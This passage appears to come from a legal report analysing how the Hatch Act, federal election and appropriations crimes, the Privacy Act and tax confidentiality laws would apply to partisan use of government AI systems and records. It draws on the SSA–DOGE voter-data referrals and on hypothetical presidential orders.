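Democracy Forward, which represents the plaintiffs in the Maryland case, sued for the referrals and obtained heavily redacted copies (*Investigating Data-Sharing of Americans' Sensitive Information*, 2026). The papers that the Social Security Administration (2026) released include a letter alleging that one employee may have worked with the advocacy group in his official capacity and used SSA email and equipment for a partisan purpose. On both complaint forms, SSA ticked the boxes for misuse of official authority and for political activity on duty.

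The legible emails show voter data coming into SSA. The group offered several data sets, and on March 25 it sent a password-protected link to the information the DOGE staff had requested. The agreement allowed them to use the voter data only for politics, elections, redistricting or purposes the law specifically authorised. One email in May had an attachment whose title described it as examples of election fraud that changed outcomes, and contact continued into June.

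Democracy Docket's *New records show paper trail of DOGE voter data pact* described the documents as evidence that officials planned to share sensitive voter data with the group. The readable parts do not go that far, because the transfer they record went the other way. (The outlet's founder chairs Democracy Forward's board.)

The public still does not know whether any SSA data reached the group. The government's lawyers told the court that the DOGE staff could have been asked to match SSA data to the voter rolls, but that SSA had not yet seen evidence that data had been shared. Bisignano later reported that SSA had searched its electronic records, reviewed a year of emails from temporary government employees and made forensic copies of the hardware the people involved had used. It again found "no evidence" that data had gone to the group.

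The timing partly supports SSA. The agency cut off the DOGE team's access to personal data around noon on March 24, hours before the signed agreement went out. But staff could have copied data earlier. From March 7 to 17 they shared files through Cloudflare, an outside service that SSA had not approved, and SSA could not determine what the files contained or whether they were still there. No public evidence connects those files to the advocacy group. A team member also had access to a call-centre system containing personal data from April to June. The Social Security Administration's *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order* (2026) states that there was no evidence that anyone had used this access to view personal data.

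Another reason to treat "no evidence" cautiously is that the agency had earlier made misstatements to the court that it believed at the time. Vladeck, a law professor, counted six material misstatements that the January filing corrected, five of them from declarations by SSA officials.

The group's name is still secret. Democracy Forward suspects that it is based in Arizona, because the agreement uses definitions from Arizona regulations and resembles a form that the Republican Party in Maricopa County posted. Churchwell (2026), of the Public Interest Legal Foundation, told members of Congress who had asked about such contacts that the foundation had no records of communications with most of the people they named. Many of the redactions rely on an exemption for law enforcement records, and Democracy Forward also takes the redactions as a sign of ongoing investigations. They are weak evidence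 of a criminal case, because they could be protecting only OSC's own inquiry.

This case differs from the matching order because the request came from an outside group, and the released documents do not show that the president or the White House was involved, that staff used an AI system or that anyone completed a match. The timing would also be awkward for OSC, because the group wanted to overturn elections that had already taken place. Section 7323(a)(1) covers "interfering with" an election result as well as affecting one, so that charge is probably easier to prove than political activity on duty, for which OSC would have to show a partisan aim.

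The signer's departure may not end the case, because OSC had resumed cases against former employees the day before SSA made its referrals. The MSPB cannot dismiss or suspend someone who has left, but it could still impose the Act's other penalties, such as a ban on federal employment.

The lawsuit has continued without settling what happened to the data. On April 10, 2026, the full Fourth Circuit appeals court cancelled an earlier order against DOGE's access because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, but it called the government's conduct "alarming", according to Democracy Docket's *Court orders probe of DOGE's secret voter data deal after 'alarming' revelations*. Four days later, Judge Hollander allowed the plaintiffs to demand documents and answers from the government. The government objected that the case was moot because the DOGE team had left SSA, and that the lawsuit had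 challenged only the team's access to data, not its misuse. In June she refused to withdraw her order, as Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says* reported.

In November another watchdog, American Oversight, sued SSA for emails and texts about DOGE's handling of personal data. SSA had produced nothing in response to the group's requests, according to *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests* (Bracken, 2026). By early December 2026, OSC had announced no result on either referral.

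### What the record shows about deterrence

The Act probably deters ordinary employees, although nobody can count the violations this prevents. These employees can lose weeks of pay or their jobs, and the demand for advisory opinions suggests that many of them seek advice before acting.

The Hatch Act is much weaker against senior appointees. Since 2019, a proven case has usually ended in a public finding that the president ignored or that came after the official had left. Such findings may deter some officials who care about their reputations. But the Office of Special Counsel found that Peter Navarro had violated the Act in Trump's first term, and he returned to the White House in the second and now faces a new complaint.

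Most of these cases also concern officials' public statements. Partisan work on government data is harder to detect, and SSA found the agreement only by chance, about eight months after it was signed. SSA then reported its former staff to OSC and the court, which is evidence that internal controls can work, though in this case too late to stop the work or remove the signer. A president who gave the matching order to a few loyal appointees could reasonably expect a similar delay. If the order came in the spring of an election year, OSC might not hear of it until after the vote.

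Criminal penalties might deter an appointee who is not worried about the Hatch Act, unless that person expects a pardon. According to American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?* (2026), a whistleblower has alleged that a former DOGE engineer copied Social Security databases onto a thumb drive for use at a new employer, and told a colleague that he expected a presidential pardon if this turned out to be illegal. The allegation is unproven and separate from the voter data agreement.

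## Election crimes and the rules on federal money

Criminal law covers some people whom the Hatch Act leaves out. The offences closest to partisan use of a federal AI system are in Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Five concern elections and political pressure, and two punish conspiracies. The Justice Department explains the election offences in a manual for prosecutors. The eighth edition, from 2017, was still current in January 2026, according to the department's *Election Crimes Branch*.

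| Section | Who can commit it | Act | State of mind | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 594 | "Whoever" | Intimidating, threatening or coercing a voter, or trying to | Purpose of interfering with a vote in a federal election | 1 year |
| 595 | A person "employed in any administrative position" | Using official authority | Purpose of affecting a federal candidate's nomination or election | 1 year |
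| 600 | "Whoever" | Promising a job, contract or other benefit that depends on an Act of Congress | Offering it in return for political activity | 1 year |
| 607 | Anyone, expressly including the president | Soliciting or receiving a political donation in a federal workplace | Awareness that the place is federal | 3 years |
| 610 | "Any person" | Intimidating, threatening, commanding or coercing a civilian executive branch employee over political activity, or trying to | None stated, but courts usually require knowledge of the key facts | 3 years |
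| 241 | Two or more people | Agreeing to injure, oppress, threaten or intimidate someone over a federal right | Intent to interfere with the right | 10 years, or more if someone dies |
| 371 | Two or more people | Agreeing to commit a federal crime or to defraud the United States, followed by a step towards it | Intent to achieve that aim | 5 years, or the lower maximum if the aim is only a misdemeanour |

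A separate sentencing statute sets the fines. An individual faces up to $250,000 for a felony and up to $100,000 for one of the one-year misdemeanours. A court can instead impose twice the gain or loss the crime caused, if that is more.

### What the offences require

Section 594, the U.S. Code's *Intimidation of voters* offence, covers frightening voters, not persuading them. Flattering letters would not violate it, even if a million were sent, but letters warning that immigration agents will be waiting at the polling place might. It would not matter that an AI system wrote the letters, because the person who receives the threat is a human voter.

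Prosecutors have also used section 241 against lies about how to vote. In 2023 a jury convicted Douglass Mackey, who had posted images in 2016 telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. An appeals court reversed the conviction in July 2025 because the evidence did not show that Mackey had knowingly joined an agreement.

Section 595 is unclear about whether its funding condition applies to federal employees. The text in the U.S. Code refers to activity that the federal government finances, at least partly, through "loans or grants". Agencies normally pay for their AI systems from their own budgets, so if the condition applied to federal employees, most work on a federal AI system would fall outside the section. The condition is probably better read as applying only to state and local employees, whom Congress added in 1940. The Justice Department avoids the problem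 by describing the condition loosely, as activity that the United States finances.

Section 600 could apply to a president who offers an AI company a contract renewal if it runs a campaign job, because that would be promising a federal benefit for political activity. Section 601 covers threats to withhold government work or a programme benefit to obtain a contribution, including a contribution of services. Section 599 of the U.S. Code, *Promise of appointment by candidate*, separately forbids candidates, including a president seeking re-election, to promise jobs in return for support.

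Such cases are hard for prosecutors to win. In *United States v. Cicco*, local officials demanded political services from part-time public employees and denied permanent jobs to those who refused. A jury convicted them under section 601 and a bribery statute, but the appeals court reversed both sets of convictions. It held that the bribery statute did not cover demands for political work, and that section 601 required an express threat or a specific promise. The section 601 requirement might also protect a president who only hinted to a supplier what was at stake.

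The Justice Department suggests section 371 as a felony alternative where officials corrupt the fair and impartial running of a federal programme. Since 1924 the Supreme Court has read "defraud" in that section to cover obstructing a lawful government function by dishonest means, as well as cheating the government out of money. Aides who recorded a campaign job as a software test, for example, would be using the dishonest means that prosecutors must prove.

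### The clear statement rule

Only section 607 names the president. For the other six, a court would have to decide whether the clear statement rule excludes the president from their general words.

Lawyers usually take the rule from the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 28 U.S.C. § 458 to Presidential Appointments of Federal Judges* (1995). President Clinton had nominated William Fletcher to an appeals court where Fletcher's mother was a judge, although a statute barred judges' close relatives from any office in the same court. OLC advised that the statute did not apply to presidential appointments of judges. It reasoned that a law should not be read to cover the president unless it does so expressly, if covering the president might conflict with the office's constitutional powers, which include choosing judges.

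OLC gave two reasons for the rule. Courts avoid interpretations that raise serious constitutional questions, and Congress should not shift power between the branches without openly considering the issue. OLC relied mainly on *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), which concerned a statute that lets courts review the actions of each "authority" of the government. The statute listed exceptions, and the president was not among them. The Supreme Court still held that the statute did not cover the president, because Congress had not expressly included him.

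The rule's scope is less certain. In 1969 William Rehnquist, then head of OLC, wrote that statutes exclude the president unless there is a specific indication that Congress meant to include him. The 1995 opinion acknowledged that this might be too broad. It also recognised that the rule does not apply when applying a statute to the president raises no separation-of-powers question. It gave the example of the federal bribery statute, which covers presidents without naming them because the Constitution gives them no power to take bribes.

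Goldsmith (2019), in *The Mueller Report’s Weak Statutory Interpretation Analysis*, defended a strict version of the rule. The obstruction of justice statutes generally cover "whoever" commits the act, but Goldsmith argued that they do not apply where they would arguably limit a president's constitutional power, such as the power to dismiss the FBI director. They could apply to pressure on witnesses, which normally involves no such power. Special Counsel Robert Mueller had concluded that the statutes covered both kinds of act, and Just Security's *Why Robert Mueller Is Right That the Obstruction Statutes Apply* agreed. A response in Lawfare objected that the strict rule leads to absurd results, since the perjury statute does not name the president either.

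Even on Goldsmith's version, a president who ordered civil servants to write party leaflets could face a charge, because that is not a constitutional function of the presidency. The president's lawyer would argue that instructing executive branch staff is a constitutional function. That argument is much stronger for an order to investigators than for an order to write leaflets.

### Which offences reach the president

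Section 607 has named the president since Congress rewrote it in 2002. Before that, government lawyers had to infer from older wording whether it covered him. *The President* (1979), an Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) opinion, examined a lunch that President Carter held at the White House in August 1978 for about 20 Democratic donors and fundraisers. OLC concluded from the Senate debates of 1882 that "officer" in the statute included the president, but it thought the lunch was probably lawful. The dining room sometimes served as part of the president's home, and OLC called the Democratic National Committee's payment of the bill "clear evidence" that the event was not official.

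Section 610 applies to "any person". Congress passed it in 1993, in the same law that rewrote the Hatch Act and kept the president outside the civil rules. The section uses the Hatch Act's definition of "employee" for the victim of the crime but not for the offender. The natural inference is that Congress knew how to exempt the president and chose not to. *Franklin* weakens that inference, because the Supreme Court exempted the president from a statute even though Congress had left him off its list of exceptions. Goldsmith also notes that the Justice Department once read a consumer-credit law covering any "person" as excluding the president. Section 610 probably covers a president who orders staff to campaign, but no court has decided the question.

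Section 595 is the least likely of the three to reach a president, because it covers someone "employed in any administrative position" and few people would describe a president that way. The Justice Department reads it more broadly, as applying to all public officials, elected or appointed. But courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a prosecutor would be unwise to rely on section 595 alone.

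### Where the wording misses AI

Section 610 makes it a crime to command a federal employee to do political work, such as producing campaign leaflets. If the president gives the same instruction to an AI system, the campaign still gets its leaflets, but the offence has no victim because no employee was commanded.

The gap is narrower if the president involves another person at any stage. Section 610 also covers attempts, so a president who orders an engineer to run the job may already have committed the crime, even if the engineer refuses and the president then runs it alone. The engineer would also be a witness. Using an AI agent to pass instructions to staff would probably not protect the president either, because a person can give a command through a machine just as they can through a letter.

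Section 610 also does not cover some human operators, because uniformed personnel and contractors' staff are not "employees" under the Hatch Act. Section 609 covers only officers who use military authority to influence a service member's vote or to make members march to a polling place. Ordering a sailor to generate campaign advertisements on GenAI.mil would violate neither section, although the sailor's own conduct could breach the military directive on political activity.

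The conspiracy offences require a second human conspirator, so a president cannot conspire with a model, even one that plans the work, suggests improvements and carries them out over several days. Someone in the campaign who agreed in advance to the use of the government's system could be the other conspirator, since neither section 241 nor section 371 requires both people to be officials.

Section 595 requires the use of "official authority". As with the Hatch Act, it is unclear whether this covers a person who only types a prompt, because that person is mainly using access to the system rather than official authority. Prosecutors could argue that the person has access only because of their office. That argument is stronger for a restricted system full of government records than for a chatbot open to most federal staff.

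A computing job is hard to describe as a donation under section 607, because the government supplies the computing, not a donor. The section becomes relevant if the system writes appeals for money. In *United States v. Thayer* (1908), the Supreme Court held that section 607's predecessor covered written requests as well as spoken ones. According to the Justice Department, most section 607 matters have involved computer-generated mailings that reached federal offices by mistake. The Department usually asks the sender to remove those addresses, and it considers prosecution only if the sender keeps ignoring warnings.

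### Spending and government property

The Purpose Statute, in Title 31 of the U.S. Code, requires agencies to spend appropriations "only" on the objects for which Congress made them. Congress appropriates no money for party leaflets, so spending an agency's AI budget on them violates the statute. The statute itself sets no penalty for the person who authorised the spending.

The Antideficiency Act forbids federal officers and employees to spend or commit more than an appropriation makes available. The GAO also treats spending on an improper purpose as a violation if no other appropriation could lawfully have paid for it. An official who violates the act may face workplace discipline. Under the act, a knowing and wilful violation carries up to two years in prison and a $5,000 fine. No conviction under the act is publicly known.

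How the agency pays for its AI system affects the case. If it pays a supplier for each request, every campaign prompt commits public money to an unlawful purpose. If it owns the chips, it has already bought them for a lawful purpose, and the campaign job adds little expense beyond electricity. Prosecutors would then struggle to identify the unlawful expenditure, even if the job used a lot of computing power.

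The Antideficiency Act applies to an "officer or employee", so the clear statement rule again raises the question of whether the statute covers the president. One precedent weighs against covering him. In 1989 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) read a criminal statute that once barred the use of appropriated money to lobby members of Congress as not fully applying to the president. OLC explained in 1995 that a broad reading would have restricted the president's constitutional role of recommending legislation. Campaign advertisements have no comparable basis in the Constitution, so the precedent should carry less weight here.

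Section 641 of Title 18 deals more directly with misuse of property. It covers "whoever" steals government property, including records, money and any "thing of value", or knowingly converts it to private use. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, or one year if the property is worth $1,000 or less. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the use wrongful.

The hardest case for prosecutors is *United States v. Collins* (1995), from the federal appeals court in Washington. A Defense Intelligence Agency analyst had used the agency's classified computer system to write and store hundreds of documents about ballroom dancing. The court accepted that section 641 could cover intangible property such as computer time, but it reversed his conviction for using the system because prosecutors had not shown that he seriously interfered with the government's use of it. The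 court upheld his conviction for using the agency's copying supplies.

Under *Collins*, running a campaign job overnight on idle chips might not be conversion, but the case would be much stronger if the job delayed an agency's own work. Investigators would therefore need to know what other jobs were waiting to run, which an agency might not record unless it has a reason to.

### Campaign finance law and the aircraft rule

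Federal campaign finance law limits contributions to candidates and parties and requires campaigns to report them. A contribution can be a service or anything else of value, but it must come from a "person", which the statute defines to exclude the federal government and its authorities. Under a literal reading, half a million dollars' worth of government computing given to a campaign would not be a contribution.

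A prosecutor could argue that the donor was the individual who arranged the work, because an individual is a "person". The defence would reply that the computing belonged to the government and was not that individual's to give. That reply is weakened by the fact that somebody who steals money and gives it to a campaign has still made a gift. But the definition leaves room for doubt, and the survey *Election Law Violations* notes that the crime requires a person to act "knowingly and willfully". The Federal Election Commission can impose civil fines on its own, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. A knowing and wilful violation involving $25,000 or more in a year carries up to five years in prison.

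The law is stricter with private suppliers. It bars federal contractors from contributing to federal campaigns, so a company with a government AI contract could not lawfully do the same work free of charge for the president's party.

Campaign travel is a possible model for closing the gap. Presidents fly on government aircraft for security reasons even when the trip is political. Federal Election Commission rules require the campaign to pay for the people travelling on its behalf, generally at their share of the price of chartering a comparable aircraft. The government pays for security. This method involves identifying the political users, finding a commercial price for what they used, and billing the campaign.

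All three would be possible for a federal AI system that kept a record of each job. Who paid would also help show whether an act was official. The Office of Legal Counsel reasoned in 1979 that a president who charges a White House event to public funds implicitly treats it as official, whereas payment by the party suggests that it is not.

The comparison has limits. A president has to use the secure aircraft but can run campaign work on a commercial AI model. Some government systems also have no commercial equivalent, because their value comes from records that outsiders cannot legally pay to use. Reimbursing the government for computing time would not make it legal to search tax files for the party. A reimbursement rule could also let incumbents pay for an otherwise forbidden use that their opponents could not buy.

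### What a campaign job might cost

Suppose staff use 1,000 AI chips for a week to model voters and to write and test millions of tailored messages. Chip rental prices vary with the chip and the contract, so this example assumes a round $3 per chip per hour:

1,000 chips × 168 hours × $3 = $504,000

At $2 an hour the job would cost $336,000, and at $6 it would cost $1,008,000.

The maximum Hatch Act civil penalty of $1,365 is less than 0.3 per cent of the computing's $504,000 value. The maximum fine for a one-year misdemeanour, such as a section 595 offence, is about a fifth of that value, and the ordinary felony fine of $250,000 is about half. Only the alternative fine of twice the loss, which would be $1,008,000, exceeds it. Prosecutors would have to prove the loss first, and a defendant could argue that the chips would otherwise have been idle.

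The job uses computing worth $3,000 an hour. If the use counts as conversion, it passes the $1,000 threshold for a ten-year offence under section 641 after 20 minutes. It passes the $25,000 threshold in campaign finance law after about eight hours and 20 minutes, if government computing counts as a contribution. Section 641 defines value as the highest of several measures, including market value, so prosecutors could use the rental price even if the government's own costs were lower.

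For a small job, such as making a few advertisements, a president might use one chip for an hour, which costs $3 at the same price. If section 641 applied, the offence would be a misdemeanour, though the advertisements could be worth a great deal to the campaign. As computing gets cheaper, statutes that grade offences by the value of the property taken can therefore carry lighter penalties for the same misuse.

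### The four orders under these laws

Section 610 fits the messaging order best because the president has commanded employees to work for a party, and the offence does not require a threat. An aide who passes on the command could be charged with the same crime. The defence might say that staff volunteered, so investigators would need the wording of the instruction and evidence of what would have happened to anyone who declined. Section 595 is a possible second charge against managers. The spending violation is clear, but conversion under section 641 depends on whether the job displaced government work.

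The matching order can support the same section 610 charge, and more serious ones depending on what the party does with the lists. Contacting likely supporters does not injure anyone's right to vote, but section 241, which carries a ten-year maximum sentence, could apply if officials and party workers agreed to challenge registrations they knew to be valid. Section 641 is also easier to use here, because it expressly covers government records as well as things of value. Disclosing the files may also be a crime in itself, depending on the laws protecting each set of records.

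The 1939 ban on giving campaigns the names of people on relief is now section 605, printed with the U.S. Code's *Solicitation of political contributions* section. It covers lists of people who get benefits under a law funding "work relief or relief purposes", and it punishes anyone who receives such a list for political purposes. The maximum sentence is one year in prison. Social Security pensions don't fit the word "relief" well, because workers earn them through payroll taxes. The ban would more plausibly cover a list of people on a needs-based benefit, but a court might still confine the 1939 wording to programmes like those of the Depression.

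The example under section 595 in the Justice Department's manual is the most useful guidance on the file-search order. In that example, an appointed policymaker violates the section by basing a specific government decision on an intent to influence votes for or against an identified federal candidate. That describes an official who opens files on one opponent to damage that opponent. Under the manual, the link between the decision and the intent must be clear. A search that turned up real evidence of a crime would make that link less clear.

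It would be much harder to charge the president over the same search. Section 595 may not cover presidents, and a charge under section 610 would require a court to accept that searching government files is "political activity". A court would also apply the clear statement rule before considering immunity, and that rule is at its strongest here because directing investigations is a presidential power. The spending rules add little, because Congress funds investigators to search investigative files.

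In the solo order, section 610 has no victim, and sections 241 and 371 have no second conspirator unless someone in the campaign agreed to the plan. Section 594 applies only if the advertisements threaten voters. Section 607 could apply if they ask for donations and the president wrote and sent them from the Oval Office. Under OLC's 1979 reasoning, it probably would not apply if the president did this upstairs in the White House residence. That leaves section 641, which covers "whoever" converts government property. The president has no obvious constitutional power to use a system that the government built for other work, so the clear statement rule should be a smaller obstacle. But the computing might be worth only a few dollars, and under *Collins* the prosecutor would have to show that the president's use of the system seriously interfered with the government's.

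## Privacy crimes and the use of federal records

The matching and file-search orders depend on government files about named people, and the general law on such files is the Privacy Act of 1974. Congress passed it after public outcry over 1960s proposals for a federal data centre that would have combined agencies' records on each person, as a federal judge in Washington, Sooknanan (2026), recounted in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*. A frontier model with access to several agencies' files could do much of what that data centre would have done.

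### What the Privacy Act forbids

Section 552a(b) of Title 5 forbids an agency to disclose a record about an individual "by any means of communication" without that individual's written consent, unless an exception applies. A record is any information about an individual that an agency keeps with a name, number or other identifier. The ban covers records in a "system of records", a set of files from which the agency retrieves information by such an identifier.

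The Act has about a dozen exceptions. An agency may show a record to its own staff if they need it to do their jobs. It may also disclose a record for a "routine use" that is covered by a published agency notice and compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Sooknanan explained that courts look for a "meaningful degree of convergence" between the purposes of disclosure and collection. Helping a political party is not an official duty and is unrelated to a purpose such as paying pensions, so neither exception covers a partisan order if officials describe it honestly.

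Courts have not settled how much need staff must show to get access to records. In June 2025 a federal judge in New York found that the Office of Personnel Management had probably broken the Privacy Act by opening its records to DOGE staff who had no need for them. Two months later, in *American Federation of Teachers v. Bessent*, a divided Fourth Circuit panel was more sympathetic to the government, reasoning that people sent to modernise an agency's computers might need broad access. An official could describe almost any AI project as modernisation, so a prosecutor would need evidence of what the project was really for.

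Section 552a(e)(7) forbids agencies to maintain a record of how someone exercises First Amendment rights, such as by joining a political party, unless a statute or the person expressly authorises the record or it is pertinent to an authorised law enforcement activity. "Maintain" includes collecting and using. Breaking this rule is not a crime. In an August 2026 court brief, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (2026), a privacy group, argued that the section bars the Justice Department from demanding complete state voter lists.

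The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020) describes three misdemeanours in section 552a(i). An agency officer or employee commits the first by wilfully disclosing a record to someone not entitled to it, knowing that the law forbids disclosing that specific material. The second is wilfully keeping a system of records without publishing the required notice. The third, which "any person" can commit, is obtaining a record from an agency under false pretences. Each offence carries a fine of up to $5,000 and no prison term.

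The phrase "specific material" in the Privacy Act can defeat a case. On March 3, 2025, a DOGE team member at the Social Security Administration (SSA) emailed an encrypted file to the Department of Homeland Security and to a DOGE-affiliated employee at the Labor Department. SSA believes the file held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, but it has not been able to open it. In a letter, the House Oversight Democrats (2026) called this potentially 1,000 violations of the Privacy Act. Unless investigators can open the file, they will struggle to prove what information was disclosed.

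### When a model reads the files

Suppose a Social Security analyst who is entitled to see benefit records has a federal AI system read all of them and rank the people in them by likely party. The analyst has misused the records, but the main criminal clause probably doesn't apply because it is hard to find a disclosure. The system is software, not a "person", and the rankings have stayed inside the agency with someone who already had access.

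A colleague who gave the files to an analyst with no official need for them would be easier to charge, because the Privacy Act treats that as a disclosure even when both work for the same agency. Running the model on an outside company's servers might not count as a disclosure. When a contractor operates a system of records for an agency, the Act applies to that system and treats the contractor's staff as agency employees under its criminal clause.

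The offence of keeping a system of records without public notice fills part of the gap. If the analyst saves the rankings so that staff can look people up by name, the agency has a new system of records, and the law required it to publish a notice first. An agency is unlikely to give notice that it ranks citizens by party loyalty, so the people who built the system could be guilty even if nobody outside the agency ever saw it.

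The position changes once a list of named people goes to the party, because the party is not entitled to the records and no routine use covers the disclosure. Emailing the list, reading it aloud or giving the party a login would each be a disclosure. Totals are different because they identify nobody. Antonio Gracias, an investor who worked with DOGE at Social Security, told a Wisconsin rally in March 2025 that a sample comparison of agency data with voter rolls had found noncitizens who had registered and voted, according to Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026). Such a claim can be useful to a campaign, and making it discloses no one's record.

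### Whether the White House is an agency

The Privacy Act's main criminal clause covers officers and employees of an "agency", as defined in the Freedom of Information Act. That definition mentions the Executive Office of the President, but in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee* (1980) the Supreme Court read it to exclude the president's immediate personal staff and units whose only function is to advise and assist the president.

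Judge Royce Lamberth declined to apply that reading to the Privacy Act. In *Alexander v. FBI* (1997), a case about the Clinton White House obtaining FBI background files on former Republican officials, he held that the Act covered the White House Office because the Act's purpose was to protect privacy. In 2000 he found that President Clinton had committed a criminal violation of the Act by releasing letters from Kathleen Willey, who had accused him of sexual misconduct. The appeals court called such pronouncements on criminal conduct inappropriate and said the White House could keep its own view of the Act until a higher court decided the point.

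Other trial judges disagreed with Lamberth, including in *Barr v. Executive Office of the President* (2000) and *Jones v. Executive Office of the President* (2001). In *Wilson v. Libby* (2008), the D.C. Circuit also treated the offices of the president and vice president as outside the Act. A lawyer today should assume that the Act does not cover the White House Office.

If so, an agency employee who sends a record to the White House is disclosing it outside the agency and needs an exception. A White House aide who then forwards it to the party is not an "officer or employee of an agency", so the disclosure offence does not cover the aide. The false pretences offence covers any person, so an aide who obtained Social Security files for the party by claiming to need them for a fraud review could be guilty of it.

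### Tax records

The tax code is much stricter. Section 6103 makes returns and "return information" confidential unless the code authorises disclosure, so an agency cannot create a new exception by publishing a notice. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (2026), the D.C. Circuit rejected a challenge to the IRS's agreement to share data with immigration authorities because the court read the statute as authorising the disclosure. No part of section 6103 authorises disclosure to help a political party.

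Under section 7213, a federal officer or employee who wilfully discloses return information without authority commits a felony. Section 7213A makes it a crime to inspect that information without authority. Congress enacted it in 1997, largely because of Richard Czubinski, an IRS employee in Boston who had browsed files on people in David Duke's presidential campaign and on a politician who had beaten him in a city council race. An appeals court had reversed his fraud convictions earlier that year because he had only looked at the files.

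Section 7213A therefore fills the gap that the Privacy Act leaves, as long as "inspect" covers what an AI system does. The code defines inspection as any examination of a return. If a model reads a hundred million returns and staff see only its conclusions, the staff's lawyers can argue that no human examined a return. Prosecutors would answer that an official who runs a search is examining the returns with a tool, as IRS staff do every day. The prosecutors have the better argument, though no court appears to have considered it in a case involving an AI model.

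Under section 6103(g), a president can lawfully obtain someone's tax return by personally signing a request that names the taxpayer and gives a specific reason. The president must then report the request to a congressional committee. The procedure would be useless for sorting millions of voters, but a president could try to use it against one opponent.

Section 7217, which Congress passed in 1998, forbids the president to ask an IRS officer or employee, "directly or indirectly", to start or stop an audit or other tax investigation of a particular taxpayer. The ban also covers the vice president, the staff of both their offices and cabinet secretaries other than the attorney general. Any IRS employee who gets such a request must report it to the Treasury's tax inspector general, and wilfully failing to report carries the same penalty as making the request. Because the section expressly names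 the president, it satisfies the clear statement rule, although presidential immunity might still prevent a trial.

A president who could instruct an IRS AI model to flag a rival's returns for audit might avoid making a request to any "officer or employee." But someone at the IRS would normally have to carry out the audit, and a prosecutor could describe the flag as an indirect request to that person.

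### Social Security, census and surveillance laws

The privacy offences differ mainly in whether they punish disclosing information, looking at it or using it.

| Law | Who can commit it | Act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act, 5 U.S.C. 552a(i) | Agency staff; "any person" for false pretences | Disclosing a record, keeping an unannounced system, or obtaining a record by deceit | $5,000 fine |
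| Tax disclosure, 26 U.S.C. 7213 | Federal staff, tax contractors and some others | Wilfully disclosing return information | 5 years |
| Tax inspection, 26 U.S.C. 7213A | Federal staff, tax contractors and some others | Wilfully inspecting return information | 1 year |
| Audit requests, 26 U.S.C. 7217 | President, vice president, their staffs and most of the cabinet | Wilfully asking the IRS to start or stop an audit | 5 years |
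| Social Security files, 42 U.S.C. 1306 | "Any person" | Disclosing files except as regulations allow | 5 years |
| Social Security numbers, 42 U.S.C. 408(a)(8) | "Whoever" | Disclosing, using or compelling disclosure of a number in violation of federal law | 5 years |
| Census, 13 U.S.C. 214 | Sworn census staff, current or former | Publishing or communicating confidential answers | 5 years |
| FISA, 50 U.S.C. 1809 | Any person, for surveillance under colour of law | Intentional unauthorised surveillance, or using or disclosing the results | 5 years under the 1978 act |
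| Wiretap Act, 18 U.S.C. 2511 | "Any person" | Intentionally intercepting a communication, or knowingly using or disclosing one that someone intercepted illegally | 5 years |

Section 1306 dates from 1939, when Congress put the Social Security Board's own confidentiality rule into statute. The Social Security Administration's staff manual, *Penalties for Violation of the Information Laws* (2024), describes a violation as a misdemeanour with a one-year maximum, but the statute now makes it a felony. The agency writes the exceptions to section 1306 by regulation, so a compliant commissioner could try to widen them. Section 408(a)(8) is more useful against an AI project because it covers using a Social Security number as well as disclosing it, though prosecutors would still have to show that the use broke another federal law.

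Census law forbids officials to use people's answers for anything except statistics, but its criminal section punishes only publishing or communicating the answers. A census employee who used an AI model to target voters based on individual census forms would break the confidentiality rule, but might not commit that crime until someone received the results.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) governs electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence, and the Wiretap Act protects phone calls and electronic messages more broadly. Both apply when officials collect communications without authority. Using a model to search messages the government has already lawfully collected is not a new interception, even if the search breaks the rules on who may query the database. But if the original collection was illegal and the official knows it, feeding the messages to a model would count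 as using them, which both laws also prohibit.

### Whether an AI inference is a protected record

If an agency stores a person's name with the system's label "likely supporter, 87 per cent", the label is probably a record under the Privacy Act, though no court appears to have ruled on a model's prediction. The Act covers "any item, collection, or grouping of information about an individual" and does not require the information to be true or to come from the individual.

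The answer is less certain if the agency does not store the score, since a model can calculate it on request and then discard it. A defendant could argue that the score was never in a system of records, because the agency had no file from which to retrieve it. In *Bartel v. FAA* (1984), which Sooknanan quoted, the D.C. Circuit said that the Act prohibits disclosing any information "retrieved from a protected record". A score that depends almost entirely on whether someone receives a disability benefit would reveal a good deal about that fact, while a score that combines dozens of facts may not reveal any of them.

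Prosecutors can also cite *Bartel* against an official who says that only the model read the files. The official in that case had ordered an investigation and then told others what it found. The court rejected the excuse that he might not have read the record, because he had played a main part in creating it.

Section 552a(e)(7) may not cover a prediction of someone's party loyalty, since a guess about how a person will vote does not describe anything the person has done. An agency that collected donation records, party registrations and petition signatures for the model to base that prediction on would have a harder time defending itself, because those records describe actual political activity.

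Tax law protects data that the IRS prepares about a person's return or tax liability, and a party score is about neither. Because the law on the model's output is so uncertain, the better charge is usually for inspecting the returns that went into it. Removing the names first might not help the defence, because the Supreme Court held in *Church of Scientology v. IRS* (1987) that deleting identifying details does not by itself end the protection of return information.

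### Court rulings on pooled data and voter rolls

The most important recent litigation concerns SAVE, a DHS system that Congress created in 1986 to check noncitizens' eligibility for benefits. After an executive order in March 2025, DHS connected it to Social Security records, added citizens born in the United States and allowed bulk searches. A government spokesperson said in April 2026 that the new system had processed more than 60 million voters' records and flagged 21,000 people as potential noncitizens (Joffe-Block, 2026, *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful*).

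The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) explains how the search works. A state uploads names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. DHS sends them to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether each item matches and whether the person is a citizen, foreign-born or dead. If the state supplied only part of a number, the Administration also gives DHS the full number. DHS then shows the state the result.

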